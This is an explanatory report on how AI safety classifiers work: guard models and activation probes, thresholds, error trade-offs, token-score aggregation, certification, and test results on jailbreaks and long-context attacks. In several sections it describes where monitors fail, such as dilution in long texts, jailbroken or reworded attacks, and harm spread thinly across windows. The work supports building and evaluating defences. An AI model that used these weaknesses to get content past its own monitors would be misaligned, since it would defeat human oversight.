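# Explaining and certifying the decisions of AI safety classifiers with mechanistic interpretability

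## What a safety classifier is, and what it means to explain or certify its decision

A safety classifier is the part of an AI system that decides whether a request, an answer or an action is harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. When a classifier judges something harmful, engineers say it *fires*. A less capable model may then answer in Fable's place, and some requests get no answer.

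The person whose request went unanswered may want to know why. Anyone who relies on the classifier will also want some assurance that its next verdict will be right. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, might help with both. The more common approach is behavioural testing, in which evaluators give a system a finite set of inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. Testing is fast and covers many cases. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two networks can produce identical test results in different ways, one by a sound rule and the other by a shortcut that happens to work on the test set. They use the word "mechanistic" only for studies that examine a network's internal parts and also make causal claims about them, usually by changing a part and observing the effect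 on the output. They also acknowledge a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing what the network will do.

### Inside the network

Most current language models are transformers, and so are most of the classifiers that guard them. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, has 32 layers. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes for one token at one layer. The list usually contains thousands of numbers, and we can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* is an arrow in this space along which a property such as harmfulness can vary.

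Each layer contains two kinds of component. *Attention heads* carry information between tokens, so that the activation for "it" can take in something from the noun that "it" stands for. An *MLP block* (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and transforms what has arrived there. Both add their output to a running sum, the *residual stream*. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a token's activation after three layers is

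h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the list the token started with, each a is the combined output of one layer's attention heads, and each m is the output of its MLP block. Much of the work on explaining verdicts rests on this sum. If a classifier computes its score as a weighted total of the numbers in h₃, a researcher can split that score into the share that each component contributed.

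### Three things that can fire

A user who complains that "the filter" blocked a question could mean any of three mechanisms, and an explanation of one may not apply to the others.

A *guard model* is a separate network that classifies another model's inputs or outputs. Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, sort prompts and responses by a predefined list of risks. A guard model has its own layers and activations, so the reason for its decision lies in the guard, not in the model it protects.

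A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the activations of the model it watches. Engineers use probes mainly because they add little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a guard model as capable as the model it watches can double the computation required, whereas a probe reuses activations the watched model has already computed. Many systems combine probes with guard models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a design in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more computation, for about 1% extra computation overall. Because a flag from the probe leads only to a closer look, engineers can let the probe flag exchanges fairly often without annoying users.

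The watched model may also refuse a request itself, since developers train models to decline dangerous requests. A refusal "fires" only in a loose sense, because it has no separate component and no threshold that an engineer can move. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that refusal is not a reliable sign of whether a model internally represents a request as harmful. They built a detector that reads harmfulness from a model's activations and tested it on disguised harmful requests that had already got past the model's refusal training. On one class of these requests, with the model Qwen2, the detector caught 75%, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%.

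### Scores, thresholds and errors

Guard models and probes usually produce a *score*, often a number between 0 and 1, and fire when the score exceeds a *threshold*. A classifier's two error rates are the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases on which it fires, and the *false negative rate*, the share of harmful cases it misses.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a classifier tends to flag harmless content or miss harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model acting as moderator, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

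The mix of traffic matters as well. Hu measured a false positive rate of 5.7% and a false negative rate of 24.9% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Suppose those rates held on 10,000 requests of which 100 were harmful (the proportion is invented, but real traffic is mostly harmless):

| | Fires | Does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 564 | 9,336 | 9,900 |

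Of the 639 requests flagged, only 75 (about 12%) are harmful. The classifier's accuracy is 94%, lower than the 99% it would reach by never flagging anything.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But a deployed classifier runs at one threshold, normally a strict one, and its performance there can be poor even when its average over all thresholds is good. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) shows how much a strict threshold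 can reduce recall, the share of harmful cases caught. It examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and finds that 99.8% of the scores are at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to tune the threshold. When the permitted false positive rate is 1%, the guard keeps only about a tenth of its recall.

The choice of threshold is a policy decision. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary, unrelated traffic. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead accepted false alarms as a safety margin, setting its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests it knew were probably benign (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It went further for biology, blocking almost all queries at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that rewritten rules and a retrained classifier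 later cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

This complicates the question of why a classifier fired. A student whose question about cell division was blocked in June 2026 had encountered what Anthropic calls a false positive, but it was one the company had chosen to accept. Studying the network's layers would not reveal that part of the reason. For the same reason, anyone who promises "correct" verdicts must say which rules define correctness. The *specification* is the exact statement of the property to be guaranteed and the inputs it covers.

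### Three claims about a verdict

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant, "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?", and a guard model correctly flags the request as unsafe. A researcher who has looked inside the guard might then claim that certain information is present there, that this information caused the decision, or that the guard's behaviour is guaranteed. Each claim is stronger than the one before.

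**Presence** means that a layer of the guard contains information about harm. The usual evidence is that a simple classifier, called a probe, can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by that layer's activations.

**The causal claim is that this information produced the verdict.** This can be false even when the information is present. The later layers may not use the information about harm, and the verdict may depend on the word "poison" instead. We would suspect this if the guard also flagged "My dog has eaten rat poison, what should I do?" while the probe at layer 20 scored that request as harmless. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, and that a successful probe cannot establish that the model uses the information it detects. To establish that, researchers have to intervene by changing the information about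 harm, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the verdict changes.

Information about harm can be present in a model's activations without causing the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that a model had accepted. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests, so the model had information about harm. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the model begins to answer, the activations grouped with those for accepted requests. *HARC* (2026) finds the same separation between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which is greatest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reports a similar structure in five model families.

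A **guarantee** is a claim that the verdict will be right for every input in a stated set, such as all requests for help in harming an animal. Even if an intervention has shown that information about harm caused the verdict on the question about the neighbour's dog, the classifier may miss the same question on page forty of a pasted document. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in use, is often enough to cause this. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Causal experiments and tests, even hostile ones, cover only the inputs on which someone ran them. Red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, shows only "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible" (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Red-Teaming*).

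A guarantee need not include an explanation, although the order of the three claims might suggest that it does. One can prove that a classifier rarely errs on some class of inputs without knowing what it responds to. For example, the dog-poison guard might meet a loose bound on its error rate while relying on a single word, as long as few of the harmless requests covered by the guarantee contained that word.

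### Certificates and certification

In this report, a *certificate* is a mathematical proof that a specification holds, either exactly or with a stated probability. *Certification* is a responsible body's decision that a system meets stated requirements. A classifier can have either without the other.

A certificate must specify the property being certified, the inputs covered, the bound (how often, if ever, the property may fail) and the assumptions behind the proof. If any of these is missing, the claim is impossible to check or much broader than what was proved. Three recent proposals specify them quite differently.

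Kezins and colleagues attempt the strict version of certification. They draw a box around the activations that known harmful texts produce just before a guard model's final step, and check whether the model's score exceeds the threshold at every point in the box. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound a guard model's average error rate on the traffic of one deployed system. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, control only the false positive rate, and test their method on classifiers that screen email for phishing.

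| | Property | Inputs covered | Bound | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kezins and colleagues | Score above the threshold | Every point in a region of activation space | No exceptions | The region represents harm |
| Lamb and colleagues | Verdict matches the true label | Prompts and responses from one fixed system | Average error below a computed figure, with 95% confidence | Labelled sample drawn independently from the same traffic; system and prompts unchanged |
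| Bista and colleagues | No intervention on a legitimate input | Legitimate inputs | Limit on the false positive rate | Calibration data and later data are exchangeable (their order carries no information) |

The guaranteed property may not be the one that matters. With the method of Bista and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails it caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%, and the guarantee does not cover the share caught. Classifiers also fail the strict version. Kezins and colleagues tested three that they had trained themselves, and although all three scored well on ordinary measures, every box contained points below the threshold.

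The proof also holds only as long as its assumptions do. Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation whenever a change in deployment alters the traffic. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about exact proofs, which hold without error inside a defined operating domain but need new validation when that domain changes. Commercial systems could need this often. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced the retrained biology classifier on 7 August, so within two months a certificate for the original would have applied to a classifier no longer in use.

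To certify a classifier, a body must judge whether the requirements are the right ones and whether the evidence is sufficient, and a proof can't settle either question. The body could certify a classifier on test results alone, or reject a valid proof because the region in activation space that represents harm leaves out much of what the body means by the term. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation came fairly close to certification in June 2026, when its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This was an expert opinion based on testing, with no bound on the error rate and no stated set of inputs. Anthropic also said that the industry had no agreed standard for judging how serious a bypass of such safeguards is.

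## How a probe turns a layer's activations into a verdict

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and returns a positive verdict if the total is high enough. Probes began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted them to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers because they take a reading without altering the network. Safety engineers keep the probe attached to the model and act on its output.

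### Training the weights

Training starts with texts labelled harmful or harmless. The set can be small. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks, on 3,175 texts. A probe will pick up on anything that separates the two labels. If every harmful example contains the word "poison" and no harmless one does, the easiest probe to fit is one that detects that word. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security lab at Ant Group, describes one countermeasure, training on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage. They removed training texts whose label a simple word-counting classifier could guess from a few words.

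The engineer then runs the model on every text and stores the activations at a chosen layer. The model itself does not change. Suppose for now that the probe reads one token per text. Each text then supplies a list of numbers x and a label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and the probe computes

z = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, and the *bias* b shifts every score by the same amount. The raw score z can be any number, and the *sigmoid* function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

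Training searches for the w and b that minimize the average *cross-entropy*. This penalty is −log p for a harmful text and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds far more to the average than a hesitant one. For a linear probe the problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Probes with extra layers lack this guarantee. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and kept the best.

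*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a different penalty, the hinge loss, which stops penalising an example once it lies far enough on the correct side. One of its designs puts 16 probes on the same layer and fires if any of them does.

The engineer sets the threshold last, using separate texts, because a probe performs better on the texts it was trained on than on new ones. In the weighted sum of errors described earlier, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. With their initial weight of 1 for missed attacks, the design they eventually selected missed 16.7% of short attacks. Raising the weight to 5 cut that to 8.6%, but false alarms on short ordinary traffic rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham,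 Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's two-stage design, compared classifiers at the threshold where each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats.

### A probe small enough to work by hand

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (2, −1), b = −1, and let the threshold be 0.5. For the activation x = (1.5, 0.5),

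z = 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

so the probe fires. For x = (0.5, 1) the raw score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.27, and the probe stays silent. If the first text really was harmful, its cross-entropy is 0.20. If it was harmless, the penalty is 1.70, and training would adjust the weights to bring the score down.

We can explain the verdict's arithmetic completely. The first number added 3, the second subtracted 0.5, and the bias subtracted 1. But we can't learn from the arithmetic what the first number stands for or whether the model itself uses it.

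Geometrically, the weight vector (2, −1) is the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, so the boundary between firing and not firing is the straight line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. Raising the threshold to 0.9 shifts the line, without changing its slope, to roughly 2x₁ − x₂ = 3.2, which puts the activation (1.5, 0.5) on the harmless side. In a real model the boundary is a flat surface in thousands of dimensions, and it behaves the same way.

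A score of 0.82 means an 82% chance of harm only if the probe is well calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe was not well calibrated, and its scores mostly understated how often a conversation was high-stakes.

In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) ran the whole procedure on a laptop with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. He took 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, stored the activation at each comment's last token, and fitted a linear probe to 1,400 of these activations. A training run took about four minutes, nearly all of it spent collecting activations. The probe scored a friendly remark about a recipe at 0.025 and an insult at 0.991, against a threshold of 0.5. It scored the insult before GPT-2 began to answer, and the software stopped the reply after one token, a line break.

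### From token scores to one verdict

A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 activations at each layer, which the probe must reduce to one verdict. Khatri read only the last token's activation, which can carry information from all the tokens before it. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also includes a last-token probe. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, this kind of probe consistently performed badly. Most designs instead compute a raw score for every token, z₁ to zₙ, and combine the scores before applying the sigmoid.

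The table compares five ways of combining token scores, using the two-number probe on two invented texts of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary tokens have the activation (0.5, 1) and score −1. One text contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens, which each have the activation (1.5, 0.5) and score 1.5. The other text is harmless, but a single token in the middle, perhaps the word "poison" in a detective story, also scores 1.5.

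| Rule | Combined raw score | Harmful passage | One stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Maximum | Largest zⱼ | 0.82, fires | 0.82, fires |
| Exponential moving average | Largest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = αzⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 | 0.82, fires | 0.56, fires |
| Maximum over rolling windows | Largest average of M consecutive scores | 0.82, fires | 0.32 |
| Attention weighting | (a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ), where aⱼ = e^(q · xⱼ) | 0.66, fires | 0.32 |

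The mean misses the harmful passage. Twenty tokens at 1.5 add 30 to the total, the other 980 at −1 subtract 980, and the average is −0.95. The sigmoid turns that into 0.28, barely above the 0.27 of a text with no harmful tokens. With these scores, more than 40% of a text's tokens would have to be harmful for the mean probe to flag it. Real probes fail in the same way. A mean probe tested by Kramár and colleagues missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks surrounded by long stretches of code.

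Taking the maximum solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long texts, because every additional token is another chance of one. Suppose that one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless text then triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time if it has 100 tokens, 10% if it has 1,000, and 63% if it has 10,000. The long harmless prompts in the Gemini tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. When Kramár and colleagues ran a probe trained with attention weighting using a maximum instead, the probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

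An exponential moving average carries part of the previous score forward, and α determines how quickly earlier scores lose weight. At α = 0.5, the value in the table, one stray token still raises the average from −1 to 0.25 and triggers the probe. At α = 0.1, the same token raises it only to −0.75, and it takes five harmful tokens in a row to bring the average above zero.

Rolling windows require several high scores close together. With a window of M = 10, at least five of the ten tokens must look harmful, so the stray word doesn't trigger a flag but the 20-token passage still does. Harm spread thinly over a long text can go undetected because no single window contains enough of it.

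In *attention weighting*, the probe learns a second list of weights, q, which determines how much each token counts. (Most versions also learn the list that produces the scores separately, but the table reuses w and b for simplicity.) The table assumes that a harmful-looking token counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one. With that weighting, the probe catches the passage in 1,000 tokens. In 10,000 tokens, the score drops to 0.36 and the probe misses it, so attention weighting delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. In the Gemini experiments, an attention probe trained only on short texts likewise missed 88% of the long attacks. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected applies attention weights inside rolling windows of ten tokens. Also without training on long texts, it missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

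Windows aren't always the best choice. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, the mean and two weighted averages did better than either kind of maximum. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole of it, whereas a request for attack code may be contained in one sentence. The right rule depends on the kind of harm and the length of the texts.

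### Judging an answer while it is being written

A probe can also score an answer as the model produces it. *PGuard* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the probe scores the request while the model reads it, giving a verdict before the answer begins, and then scores each new token as it appears. PGuard can also report a score only once every few tokens, on the grounds that risk tends to show up across phrases or passages.

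If one flag is enough to stop an answer, the system is in effect taking a maximum over the whole answer, with all the false alarms that this brings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore smooth the scores. During training they replace each raw score with the average over a sliding window of the last M = 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In use they switch to an exponential moving average, which requires the system to store only one number between tokens.

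Smoothing does not solve a harder problem with the labels. The training data label whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to nerve agents and the other to fertiliser. If every token gets its exchange's label, the shared opening is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other, and ordinary cross-entropy pushes its score towards 0.5. According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard instead labels tokens individually by generating several continuations from each partial answer and checking what share turn out unsafe, which takes a lot of compute.

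Cunningham and colleagues keep the cheap labels and change the penalty. Their *softmax-weighted loss* for one exchange is

loss = Σₜ cₜ × cross-entropy(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where cₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The weights cₜ add up to 1, and high-scoring positions get most of the weight. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those positions. A very large τ would weight all positions equally. The Anthropic team used τ = 1.

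For example, an answer might have only two scored positions, an opening at −1 and a later passage at 1.5. Softmax weighting gives them weights of 8% and 92%. If the exchange is labelled harmful, the harmless opening has a cross-entropy of 1.31. With equal weights it would add 0.66 to the loss, and training would push hard to raise its score. With softmax weights it adds only 0.10, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless with little added loss. If the exchange is labelled harmless, the passage at 1.5 is a false alarm, and softmax weighting raises its contribution to the loss from 0.85 to 1.57. This asymmetry is deliberate because in live use one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. In the team's comparisons, smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most.

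Each token's weight in the loss depends on the probe's own scores, which are close to random early in training. A few tokens that happen to score high can then dominate the loss. *SingProbe Technical Report* addresses this with a factor between 0 and 1 that grows as the probe's outputs spread out. While the outputs are similar, every token counts equally, and the weighting takes effect only as they diverge.

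He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that softmax weighting behaves much like a maximum, so a few technical terms can still make the trained probe flag an innocent conversation about biology. Adding more innocent conversations to the training data had not fixed this. They instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows and apply cross-entropy to that average. They also penalise uneven scores in harmless exchanges. Extending this penalty to harmful exchanges tended to make detection worse, since harmful content may appear in several separate passages.

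Their changes improved on the earlier loss in every domain they tested, but only slightly outside chemistry and biology. The eight windows may not be eight separate pieces of evidence, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. Eight windows can therefore cover as few as 23 tokens, and one extreme score can raise all eight. He and colleagues also report that long professional conversations full of specialist terms still cause false alarms.

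### Which layer to read

In the image networks that Alain and Bengio studied, probes improved at almost every successive layer. Language models follow this pattern less closely. McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, rose until layer 30 and then slowly declined. They chose layer 31 by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Kramár and colleagues simply used the layer halfway through the model.

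The exact choice of layer may matter little. On GPT-2, Khatri measured an AUROC of 0.82 at the layer nearest the input and between 0.84 and 0.85 at the four later layers he tried. With only 300 test comments, the differences among those four are within the margin of error.

An engineer can also use every layer instead of choosing one. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers into one long list and fit a single set of weights to it. Their probe missed about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks when it used every layer, and more when it used fewer. Activations from one layer fit on a disk, which makes it quick to try out new designs, but activations from every layer take up many times the space. For probes that use every layer, the Anthropic team recommends running the model again during training to regenerate the activations.

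Within each layer, a probe can read the residual stream or the separate outputs that the attention heads and MLP block add to it. Most work has used the residual stream. He and colleagues, who also read all layers at once, found it inferior on all three models they tried. On chemical weapons, MLP outputs beat it by 6.6 to 12 points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. This is a little surprising, because subtracting one layer's residual stream from the next recovers the sum of what the attention heads and MLP block added, so a probe that reads every layer already has much of the same information. Perhaps training finds good weights more easily when the probe receives these outputs separately.

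### Why a probe costs so little to run

The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. On Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations contain 8,192 numbers, McKenzie and colleagues estimate about 16,000 operations per token for an attention probe. A separate guard model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many.

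A probe that reads every layer takes more compute than one that reads a single layer, but still far less than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They assumed the model has 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, whereas McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of 5,376. With the larger dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token, and the classifier still needs about 12,000 times as many.

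Attention weighting looks as if it should be an exception, since each new token changes every other token's share of the total. Kramár and colleagues show that the system need not recompute anything. If Aₙ is the weighted average after n tokens, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β(zₙ₊₁ − Aₙ)

where β is the new token's share of all the weight so far. The system stores the running average and the total weight, and can discard the activations.

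Counting operations leaves out the work of getting the activations to the probe. Khatri timed eight small neural-network probes running alongside GPT-2 on a laptop processor and found that they added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time the model needed. He gives no figures for graphics processors, where the model runs much faster and the same delay would be a larger share of its running time. *SingProbe Technical Report*, which covers probes built into two widely used serving programs, reports an overhead below 0.5%.

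Serving programs can also give a probe the wrong numbers. In vLLM, for example, Llama-family models don't add each MLP block's output to the residual stream until the next layer begins, so software that takes the first list it finds at the end of a layer gets only the MLP output. A probe trained on the residual stream would still produce scores between 0 and 1 from that output, with no error message. To guard against this, Khatri's release tests run the same small models in two serving programs and check that the captured activations agree to within one part in a thousand.

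## How well probes detect harm and misconduct in language models

A probe adds so little computation that an engineer might accept one that misses more cases than a guard model would, though in some tests the probe misses fewer. The difference depends on how much live traffic differs from the training data and how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

### Traffic unlike the training data

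Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes under distribution shift. They took ordinary traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing. They set thresholds using ordinary requests unrelated to programming, then tested on programming requests, which are easier to mistake for attacks.

Four of the nine test sets contained kinds of prompt that were missing from training. Two had very long prompts in which whole code repositories surrounded a short request. The third contained attacks combined with publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), and the fourth contained attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to make them harder to recognise.

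The table compares the mean probe with the probe the team selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the model that both probes monitor. The table gives false positive rates for harmless requests and false negative rates for attacks.

| Test set | Kind seen in training? | Mean linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
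| Harmless: short ordinary requests | Yes | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: long ordinary requests | No | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: short cybersecurity questions | Yes | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless: cybersecurity conversations | Yes | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Attacks: short | Yes | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks: inside long texts | No | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks: spread over a conversation | Yes | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
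| Attacks: known jailbreaks | No | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks: rewritten by a model | No | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error over the test sets | | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

Averaging dilutes the signal in long texts, and it can also fail on short ones. When the team applied the jailbreaks to short attacks like those in the fifth row, the mean probe's miss rate rose from 14% to 70%. The selected probe caught more of the jailbroken attacks than of the plain ones, perhaps because the added text itself looks suspicious.

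The selected probe missed a quarter of the attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation, even though its training data included such attacks.

On the weighted error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, Flash scored 2.04%, better than every probe. The best probe scored 2.38%, but training it on long texts cost 22 times as much as usual. The selected probe scored 2.64%, a good result given that probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language-model classifiers. The ninth row is more relevant to an operator worried mainly about attackers rewording their requests, and there the selected probe misses twice as many attacks as Flash.

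Better probe designs may not close the remaining gap. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the best had a weighted error of 2.53%. When the team resampled the results, the selected probe and AlphaEvolve's best probe each had the lower error about half the time.

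Every classifier in the comparison missed some of the known jailbreaks. The attention-trained probe run with a maximum missed the fewest, 0.8%, but it raises far too many false alarms on long texts to be usable. All the others missed at least 2.4%. Deliberate attacks can defeat probes, and Kramár and colleagues say their improvements do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probes under a different shift, training them on conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and testing them on mostly real text. The test sets included medical records, doctor-patient dialogues, mental-health conversations and requests to models that use software tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these sets, about the same as medium-sized language models used as classifiers.

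GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with those labels. Adding only 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting markedly improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The activations already held enough information for the probe to do better, so at least some of the original shortfall came from the training data.

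Results were much weaker at a strict threshold. When 1% of low-stakes conversations were flagged, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probe can run at a lower threshold when it is used as a first stage, and it catches far more high-stakes conversations at false positive rates of 20% to 40%.

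### Adding a second classifier

The simplest way to combine the two is to let the probe decide the clear cases. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. A request below the lower one passes, a request above the upper one counts as an attack, and Gemini judges the rest. When the probe sent about 8% of cases to Gemini Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The margins of error overlap at most settings, so this is weak evidence that the combination beats Flash. It is much safer to say that the combination comes close to Flash while using it on about 8% of cases.

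Sending still more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse, because Flash makes mistakes that the probe doesn't, such as missing known jailbreaks.

McKenzie and colleagues send the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model, then average the two scores. Using a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained for the task on all conversations worked no better than using it on only 40% of them in combination with the probe. Even Gemma-3-1B, a small model that performed worse than the probe when used alone, improved the probe's results. Adding the probe to Llama-3.3-70B, their strongest classifier, reduced the computation needed but did not make it more accurate.

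A weaker classifier can improve a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each miss 2 attacks out of 100. If they miss different attacks, a high score from one can make up for a low score from the other, and the combination might catch all 100. Combining them doesn't help if they both miss the same two.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for this effect in about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers, none of whom had contributed to the training data, tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two guard models, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of its size. The probe beat the smaller guard and almost matched the larger, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This was better than Anthropic's result from a year earlier,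 when Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model being monitored.

Averaging the probe's raw score with the larger guard's allowed far fewer successful attacks than using either alone. Averaging the two guards' scores helped much less, probably because the guards rank attacks more similarly. The rank correlation between the two guards was higher than that between the probe and the larger guard, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. The results slightly overstate the benefit of combining the probe and guard, because the team chose the weights on the same attacks it used for the comparison. But equal weights did nearly as well, so this can't explain much of the gain.

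### Results from live traffic and red-teaming

Anthropic built its production system, the two-stage design described earlier, around this finding. The probe runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for the exchanges it escalates, the second stage combines its raw score with that of a guard model fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(guard)

The probe's score therefore still has slightly more than half the weight in the combined score after the guard runs. If the probe gives 2 and the guard gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, so a strongly positive probe score outweighs a mildly negative guard score.

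From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges would have led to a refusal.

A flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, and it is lower if some of the flags were correct. But we can't tell from the flag rate how much harmful traffic went unflagged, because nobody knows the true labels of a month of live conversations.

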